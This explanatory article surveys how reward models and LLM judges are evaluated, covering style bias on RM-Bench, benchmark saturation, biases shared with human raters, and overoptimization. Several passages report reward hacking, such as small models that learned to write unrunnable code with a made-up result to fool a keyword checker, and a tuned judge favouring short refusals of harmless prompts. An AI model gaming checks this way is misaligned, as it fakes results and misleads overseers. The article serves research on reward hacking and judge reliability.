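RM-Bench separates a judge's preference for style from its ability to spot mistakes. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong. For chat, the researchers prompted it to insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find one right and one wrong.

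Each answer then comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. One example asks about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a short correct answer and 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". Adding a few words to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

Each prompt has a correct answer and a wrong answer, each written in three styles, which makes nine comparisons. A comparison is easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the wrong answer is more elaborate. The matrix below uses invented numbers for one judge.

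| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | 78% | 33% | 24% |
| **Correct, detailed** | 95% | 80% | 45% |
| **Correct, Markdown** | 97% | 92% | 82% |

easy = (95 + 97 + 92) / 3 = 94.7

normal = (78 + 80 + 82) / 3 = 80.0

hard = (33 + 24 + 45) / 3 = 34.0

average = (94.7 + 80.0 + 34.0) / 3 = 69.6

The judge does worse than random guessing on the hard comparisons, even though its average is 69.6 percent. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a real reward model, had almost the same profile on chat prompts in 2024, scoring 94.7 percent on easy comparisons, 80.0 on normal and 33.9 on hard.

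A preference for elaborate style raises easy accuracy, lowers hard accuracy and doesn't affect normal accuracy, so the gain and the loss largely cancel in the average. A judge with no style bias and about 70 percent accuracy on all three kinds would have the same average as the judge in the matrix. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore a better measure of style bias than the average.

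The hard comparisons are arguably somewhat unfair in chat, where the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406. A user might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a single sentence. This concern applies much less to mathematics, where even the concise answers average about 320 tokens and a wrong final result is hard to excuse. Yet Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got only 28.4 percent of the hard mathematics comparisons right, a lower share than in chat.

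### How scores have changed

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, 70.1 percent, but its accuracy on hard comparisons was 46.6 percent. Thirteen of the 20 models with the highest averages scored below 50 percent on hard comparisons.

Scores rose sharply in 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a new series of reward models on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected using both human and model labels. The table compares some of these models (marked V2) with older ones.

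| Reward model | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

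The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't perfectly comparable. InternLM2-20B's hard accuracy was 50.7 percent in the original 2024 results but 62.8 percent in the 2025 ones. That 12-point discrepancy is still small compared with the gains of the best V2 models.

Not every newer model showed this improvement. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, using an older Skywork dataset. It scored 87.6 percent on easy comparisons, 70.6 on normal and 42.4 on hard, much like the models of 2024. Accuracy on hard comparisons also varied by subject. In one run, it was 17.8 percent for mathematics, 29.2 for code, 30.5 for chat and about 91 for safety, which raised the average to 42.

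High hard accuracy isn't always a good sign either, because a judge can achieve it by preferring plain answers. As a crude comparison, Wang, Donoway and Murfet weighted the training pairs by length alone, which taught the model to favor shorter answers. Hard accuracy rose from 42.0 to 72.0 percent, higher than that of any model in the 2024 results, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 46.3 percent because the model had acquired the opposite bias. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a milder form of this bias in reward models that score several qualities separately, where a penalty for style can make a longer correct answer lose.

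### Does a high RewardBench score predict hard accuracy?

Among the reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues list, 16 have both a RewardBench score and a hard accuracy on RM-Bench. The two measures have a correlation of 0.92 among the eight V2 models, but −0.75 among the eight older models, which come from several developers. Older models with higher RewardBench scores thus tended to do worse when style favored the wrong answer. Eight models is a small sample, and some of them share training data. Still, a developer choosing among the older models by RewardBench score would probably have picked one that was easier to sway with length and formatting.

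The two correlations are compatible. The V2 models share most of their training data and differ mainly in size and base model, so a more capable model does better on both benchmarks. The older models differ in how their developers trained them, and some may have improved their RewardBench scores by learning the style of stronger models, which doesn't help with hard comparisons.

Excellent results on RM-Bench don't rule out a formatting bias. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did well on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answers contain definite errors, but formatting still swayed it in JudgeBiasBench, where the two answers are often closer in quality.

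### Saturation and tuning to the benchmark

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation, the point where the best models score too near the maximum to be told apart. It adds that the benchmark favors reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as models improved on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 percent, their scores on other benchmarks sometimes rose, but sometimes fell or stayed the same. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data, so the leaderboard had far fewer independent results than entries.

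RM-Bench may soon have the same problem, since the best V2 model averages 96.0 percent. That model has more room to improve on RewardBench 2 (86.5 percent), where judges mostly pick the best of four answers, and on the human preferences in PPE (79.8 percent).

A saturated benchmark doesn't show that judges have become reliable, because developers can also raise scores by fitting the benchmark. In the simplest case, they do this by accident when test prompts end up in the training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) calls this problem pervasive and introduces a cleaned version of its own dataset. Scores in most categories rose after the cleaning, so leaked prompts probably weren't the main reason for that model's success.

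Developers can also tune a judge to a benchmark without training on its answers. In their main experiment, Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each of about 74,500 training pairs affected the model's errors on easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench. They then reweighted the pairs to raise accuracy on hard comparisons while lowering it on easy ones, and retrained the model. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on hard comparisons and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on easy ones, while the overall average barely changed.

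Because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test, the gain doesn't show how well the model would resist the influence of style in other data. The researchers acknowledge this and used RewardBench 2 as a partly independent check. Accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points.

The tuning also reduced accuracy on the easy comparisons for safety prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is to help, but the tuned model often preferred a short refusal to a detailed, helpful answer. Its accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent, a drop that the overall average hid. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. The procedure had given these pairs unusually low weights, apparently because the better answer was so much longer. Restoring the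 normal weights raised accuracy to 83.0 percent.

### The answers never adapt to the judge

LLMBar, JudgeBench, RewardBench, reWordBench and RM-Bench all use a fixed set of answers, written by people or models that were not trying to get a high rating from the judge under test. Wu and colleagues designed even the harshest edits in reWordBench by hand, without targeting any particular model, and they expect attacks optimized against a specific judge to do more damage.

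RM-Bench's three response styles differ only in length and Markdown, so they don't test for other preferences. Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed, for example, that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation. A policy trained against that model could learn by trial and error to leave out explanations.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also went beyond fixed answers by having reward models pick the best of n answers from Tulu 2 13B, a small open model, on programming and mathematics problems. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores produced larger gains over Tulu's ordinary answers, but the researchers show this link only in a plot, without a correlation coefficient. For policies trained with PPO, they report a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and results on later tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Those figures come from only four reward models, each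 compared on several kinds of tasks, so they are weak evidence that RM-Bench is the better predictor.

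## Why can a judge that agrees with people fail under optimization?

A judge can agree well with people and still fail under optimization because people share some of its biases, because its worst mistakes are too rare to lower its average agreement much, or because its mistakes follow a pattern that a policy can learn. Testing on more answers would help find rare mistakes but not shared biases, since the human labels would be wrong too.

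### People share some of the biases

Confident wording makes people miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Judged against the researchers' check, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors than usual in cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer.

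Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. This alone doesn't prove that the raters were biased toward assertive answers, because good answers may sound more assertive, but the errors the raters missed are hard to explain without such a bias. A judge that learned to reward confidence would agree with these raters more often.

Whether irrelevant citations help an answer depends on who the raters are. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' votes on answers from models with web search. Citations that supported an answer's claims raised its chances of winning (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, supporting citations helped and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt. A judge that rewards irrelevant citations would therefore agree more with the Search Arena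 users and less with the SciArena researchers.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,249 of the researchers' votes with the verdicts of four open LLM judges. The researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The judges preferred varied sources even more strongly, but differed from each other on the number of citations. An increase of one standard deviation in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B and had no significant effect with two of the other judges. The researchers could open the cited sources and the judges could not, so even a judge that agreed with the researchers would not have checked the references.

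These votes don't test invented references directly. The closest evidence is *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), where people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations lowered their trust, so people notice some bad references.

A mild human preference for formatting can become a strong one in a judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined part of the data behind four reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, the labels favored it 65.5 percent of the time. The researchers then had a language model write structured and plain versions of the same answers, and models preferred the structured version 89.5 percent of the time. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs and chose the Markdown version in 57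 percent of their verdicts, though with so few verdicts the figure could be anywhere from 44 to 70 percent. Four of five LLM judges chose the Markdown version almost every time.

Maximizing agreement can itself cause this exaggeration. Suppose people choose the formatted answer 57 percent of the time, and nothing else about the pair predicts their choice. A judge that also chooses it 57 percent of the time, at random, agrees with them in

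0.57² + 0.43² = 51 percent

of cases. A judge that always chooses it agrees in 57 percent, so the more biased judge gets the better score. Something similar seems to happen with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preference data lean slightly toward longer answers and that training amplifies this dramatically.

Comparing a judge's bias with people's bias can hide the part they share. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, the length bias was 12.9 percent for people and 17.3 percent for LLM judges, so the difference between them is only a quarter of the judges' bias. The Hindi annotators in *PRIMEAPE* picked the longer response as more relevant 85.6 percent of the time, and a judge that did the same would appear to have no length bias at all. (Some of those longer responses were presumably more relevant.)

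*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that developers who want a judge to agree with people should correct it only where its preferences differ from theirs, since removing its preference for a feature that people also like could widen the gap. This is good advice for predicting what people will choose, but when the goal is to find the better answer, an improvement to the judge can look like a loss because its agreement with people falls.

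People don't share all of LLM judges' biases, though. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges preferred the more flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. An agreement test can reveal such a bias only if enough of its pairs contain the cue that triggers it.

### A rare flaw barely affects agreement

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that always gets the judge's highest score. If the judge grades ordinary answers one at a time, the flaw lowers agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, for example from 85 percent to 84.9. That is less than the sampling error of most judge benchmarks. A test with 500 answers has only a 39 percent chance of containing the flaw.

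Best-of-n finds it much more often. The chance that at least one of n answers has the flaw is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

and whenever one does, the judge picks it. The table shows what this does to quality, measured in standard deviations above the policy's average answer. It assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, that flawed answers are of average quality, and that the judge ranks all the other answers perfectly.

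| n | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Quality with a perfect judge | Quality with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

When choosing among n = 10 answers, the judge is almost as good as a perfect one. At n = 1,000, the same judge, with the same agreement with people, does worse than at n = 10 because the chance of drawing a flawed answer grows much faster than the benefit of having more answers to choose from.

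Training needs fewer samples per question to reach the same point, because each reward for the flaw makes it more common. With GRPO and 64 answers per question, about 6 percent of the groups would contain the flaw at the start. If the other 63 answers in such a group all get the same lower score, the flawed answer gets an advantage of √63, or about 7.9. How quickly the flaw spreads depends partly on its exposure.

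### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still reward very different behavior. For example, suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 15 percent of ordinary answers. The first reverses 15 percent of its verdicts at random, so correct answers earn 0.85 on average and wrong ones earn 0.15. A policy can raise its average reward only by getting more answers right. The second accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase and judges all other answers correctly. Its errors are the 15 percent of ordinary answers that open with the phrase and are wrong. A policy that learns to use the phrase every time gets the full reward even if all its answers are wrong.

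Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the difference precisely. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a keyword. For random errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the average reward as

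average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*

where r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate, and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant ρ⁺. What remains is the correct reward multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as this factor is positive, the reward still points in the right direction, only more weakly.

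Some policies can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, reversing the rewards for 40 percent of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reversals reached 30 percent.

Systematic errors can do far more damage even when they are less frequent. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write code that they could not run, followed by a made-up result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Another checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct value. A narrower version, which accepted such answers on only one side of that value, made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse training result, so the initial error rate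 was a misleading way to choose between the two.

Real monitors show a similar pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors worked at least as well as real ones of similar accuracy.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a judge's score diverges from actual quality as optimization continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as training judges. They then optimized a policy against each training judge, using either best-of-n or PPO. The training judge's score (the proxy reward) kept rising, while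 the gold judge's score (the gold reward) rose at first and later fell.

To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the new policy's answers y. Here π(y) is the probability of an answer under the new policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting one. For best-of-n, the formula is simply

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

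This gives 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β how fast it declines, and both constants depend on the judge and the method. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

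Larger training judges had a smaller β, so the gains eroded more slowly. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the judges were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the peak was. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect as stopping early. PPO also used much more KL distance than best-of-n, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

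One result supports measuring judges on clean data. Two training judges with the same loss on held-out pairs tended to give similar gold rewards at n = 1,000, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. All of the judges also came from the same model family and learned from the same gold judge. The link between loss and gold reward may not hold across judges from different developers, whose mistakes are likely to differ more.

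Ordinary noise can't explain why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then on average

gold gain = proxy gain · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold reward rises less than the judge's score suggests, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the judge keeps rewarding length well after the extra length has stopped helping.

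The noise must also be free of extreme values, even if it is unrelated to quality. The rare flaw in the earlier table was unrelated to quality, but it added so much to the score that a flawed answer always won, which wiped out the gains.

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

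None of these curves include shared human bias, because Gao and colleagues treated the gold judge's verdicts as correct by definition. They note that a mismatch between people's labels and what people want would be a further source of overoptimization.

### A small average error allows a large loss

A judge's average error can be arbitrarily small while regret, the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the one that optimization produces, is close to its maximum. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share p of the starting policy's answers are flawed. The judge gives each flawed answer a 1, although its true reward is 0, and scores all other answers correctly, the best of them at 0.99. The judge's average error on the starting policy's answers is only p, but the policy that maximizes its score produces only flawed answers and earns a true reward of 0. The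 regret is therefore 0.99, however small p is.

A limit on how far the policy can move restores a guarantee. If no answer becomes more than C times as likely as it was at the start, then an average error of ε can grow to at most Cε. Among all policies within that limit, the one that scores highest with the judge satisfies

regret ≤ 2Cε

because the judge can overrate this policy by at most Cε and underrate the truly best one by at most Cε. In best-of-n, no answer becomes more than n times as likely. With the rare flaw from the table, ε is 0.001, so the average error is at most 1 percent at n = 10 and 10 percent at n = 100, close to the actual 1.0 and 9.5 percent. For a judge that is wrong about 15 percent of ordinary answers, the bound on the error already exceeds 100 percent at n = 7. Such a judge may still work well at higher n, but its agreement rate doesn't guarantee it.

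Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier result that wrong rewards in just a few states can cause almost the worst possible regret. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites another result, that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail, while a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers.

Gradient training is more forgiving than this worst case suggests, at least for a while. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a judge that is wrong only about a set of unlikely answers. They prove that training on its scores and training on the true reward give nearly the same policy up to time T if the initial probability of that set is at most

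2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where δ is the allowed difference between the two policies, Δ is the largest error, and B depends on how the model represents answers. The exponential means that the flaw must be far rarer to stay harmless in a longer run. The proof also assumes a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, so it doesn't give a safe training time for a real policy.

### When agreement is enough

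A judge's agreement with people is most useful when selection is weak. If a developer uses a judge to choose among four answers, an answer with a flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers will win only about 0.4 percent of the time. Agreement is also useful when researchers compare models that nobody tuned to please the judge, although biases toward common features such as length can still distort the ranking.

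How much selection a judge can support depends on how much preference data it learned from. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the largest possible gain in gold reward is roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization has no information left to use and may start to exploit the judge's mistakes. More data raises the ceiling very slowly, by only about 41 percent when the number of relevant comparisons grows from 1,000 to a million.

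The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, much smaller training judges, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. They used best-of-n and also reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning. The result still needs testing with real policy training and human labels.

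Agreement can also be enough when the policy can't cause the errors. If a judge scores every answer to history questions one point too low, neither best-of-n nor GRPO is affected, because both compare answers to the same question. Some errors depend on the answer but still don't become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi describe training with programming tests that accepted some wrong code. This inflated the reward, but accuracy on new problems didn't suffer, and the undeserved reward didn't grow over 800 training steps.

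It also matters whether a judge scores an answer too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues found that systematically rejecting correct answers usually only delayed learning. This held even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, because the models found other ways to write their answers. But if a judge rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing in that subject. Shang and colleagues show that scoring a mediocre answer too low can help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. An agreement rate counts these errors the same as accepting a wrong answer.

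Finally, developers can keep collecting labels on the policy's new answers and retraining the judge. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a given distance d into k such rounds would add β · d · log k to the final gold reward, if α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining corrects mistakes that people notice in the new answers, but if the raters trust confident answers too much, the judge will learn the same bias again from each round of labels.

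## Do benchmark scores predict the results of optimizing against a judge?

Benchmark scores partly predict the results of optimizing against a judge. A very low score is a good reason to reject a judge, and a high score usually goes with good results from best-of-n. But among judges that already score well, a better benchmark score often doesn't mean that training on the judge's scores will produce a better policy.

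To test this, researchers score several reward models on a benchmark, optimize the same policy against each one, and correlate the scores with the quality of the results. Training runs are expensive, so most of these studies compare fewer than 20 reward models.

### Ten judges, each serving as the gold standard

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold judge for the other nine, which made 90 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench answers and compared it with the share of the possible gain that optimization achieved:

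share of gain = (G(policy trained on the judge) − G(start)) / (G(policy trained on gold) − G(start))

G is a policy's average score from the gold judge. Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but judges with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The experiment probably overstates how useful accuracy is, because these judges have the same base model and differ mainly in random label errors.

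If a judge's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy alone would determine how much of the apparent gain is real:

real share of the apparent gain = cos²(π · accuracy)

This gives 50 percent at an accuracy of 75 percent and 79 percent at an accuracy of 85 percent. The best-of-n results included clear exceptions to this relationship. Gold reward hardly fell as n increased when one reward model was the gold judge, but it fell for nearly every judge when another was, even though the accuracies were similar.

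Wen, Lou and colleagues also looked for test pairs that would better predict optimization results. The most informative pairs for best-of-n combined a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined an excellent answer with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward the top. Accuracy on mathematics pairs predicted best-of-n results on mathematics (a rank correlation of 0.61) but hardly predicted PPO results (0.15). Using five answers per prompt instead of two helped only slightly.

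### People compare the trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes as the outcome. They selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and had each one score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labeled the top-scoring answer as chosen and a random answer as rejected. They trained Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no further scores from the reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

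The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about ±10 points. The original Llama model was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings.

The researchers' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), did better. It includes 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers, and the best predictor was how often a reward model picked the answer that the voter preferred. How well the reward model ranked 20 language models overall barely correlated with the outcome. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to people's ranking of the language models (rank correlation 0.95) but was the worst at predicting individual votes (56.6 percent). The policy trained on its preferences did no better than the original. Many wrong verdicts on individual pairs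 can cancel out in a ranking of models, but DPO learns from each pair.

PPE also tests whether a reward model can find correct answers among 32 from the same language model. These tests predicted the ratings less well than the human votes did, and mathematics was the most useful subject. On the human votes, a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

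These correlations call for caution, partly because the researchers compared 74 combinations of metric and category using only nine reward models, so some would look good by chance. The main result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which several of the same researchers helped develop. In the published figures, overall accuracy on human votes has a correlation of 0.71 with the final ratings, but only 0.28 without those two models.

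Chatbot Arena visitors supplied both the human votes and the final ratings, so the two also share biases. A baseline that favors longer answers predicted 59.8 percent of the votes, outperforming three of the nine reward models. Favoring length could therefore raise both a reward model's PPE score and its policy's rating. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the human-vote metrics predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness metrics predicted them as well as before.

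### RewardBench 2: the best of four answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. In five of its six domains, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, and guessing would score 25 percent.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the other answers |
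|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a risky request wrongly, for instance by helping |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right |

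The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scored 8, "green" 5 and "brown" 4, a policy would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so Ties counts as much as Focus despite having far fewer prompts.

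RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven tests. The correlation between the scores and the results was 0.87, which is much firmer evidence than the plot for RM-Bench. They deliberately used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that choosing among their answers made little difference. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for a developer with a strong policy.

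The researchers also trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 points over nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| As above, but trained on reversed labels (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
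| Same family as the policy, different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

In the first group, six reward models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, yet their policies' final scores were within a point of each other. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three with the highest benchmark scores, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, barely improved the policy.

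Across all 17 reward models, benchmark scores correlate with PPO results at 0.72. Without the three models that the researchers made bad on purpose, the correlation is −0.72. For the same 14 models, benchmark scores correlate with best-of-16 results at 0.66. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to avoid a terrible reward model or to choose one for best-of-n, but choosing the top scorer for PPO would have led to the worst result of the 14.

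Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, so the problem isn't specific to their benchmark. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own family, rather than using the reward model itself. The experiment covers only one policy, so it doesn't show how much a mismatch would matter for others.

### An accurate judge can teach slowly

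A judge's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but the speed of training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of a judge's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

The time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount has a proven lower bound proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times higher.

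For example, suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and two judges score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Judge A ranks all three pairs correctly. Judge B gets only two right, because it prefers the bad answer to the middling one. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the initial improvement in quality is proportional to

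Σ (quality − average quality) · (score − average score)

Judge A: 0.5 · 0.02 + 0 · 0 + (−0.5) · (−0.02) = 0.02

Judge B: 0.5 · 0.467 + 0 · (−0.333) + (−0.5) · (−0.133) = 0.30

The policy therefore improves 15 times faster at first with the less accurate judge. Multiplying Judge A's scores by a constant would remove this disadvantage, so a fair comparison needs both judges on the same overall scale. The example assumes Judge A uses the rest of its scale for answers that this policy rarely writes. With a different policy, Judge A might separate the answers well, so no single ranking of judges can be right for every policy.

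GRPO changes the result because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. For a group with one of each answer, the sum becomes 1.22 for Judge A and 0.88 for Judge B, so training is faster with the accurate judge. But the division can't help when all the scores are equal, and it magnifies noise in scores that are very close together.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with RLOO, a method that compares answers to the same prompt without this division. They trained a small policy, Pythia 2.8B, against each of six judges and used another reward model as the gold judge. They trained five of the six judges on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made the sixth by compressing the gold judge's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low reward variance.

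After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The compressed judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did.

This is good evidence that a policy can improve slowly even when its judge is accurate. It is weaker evidence that reward variance matters more than accuracy among ordinary judges, because the five ordinary judges rank in the same order on reward variance as on accuracy on the policy's own answers. The two rankings differ only when the artificial sixth judge is included.

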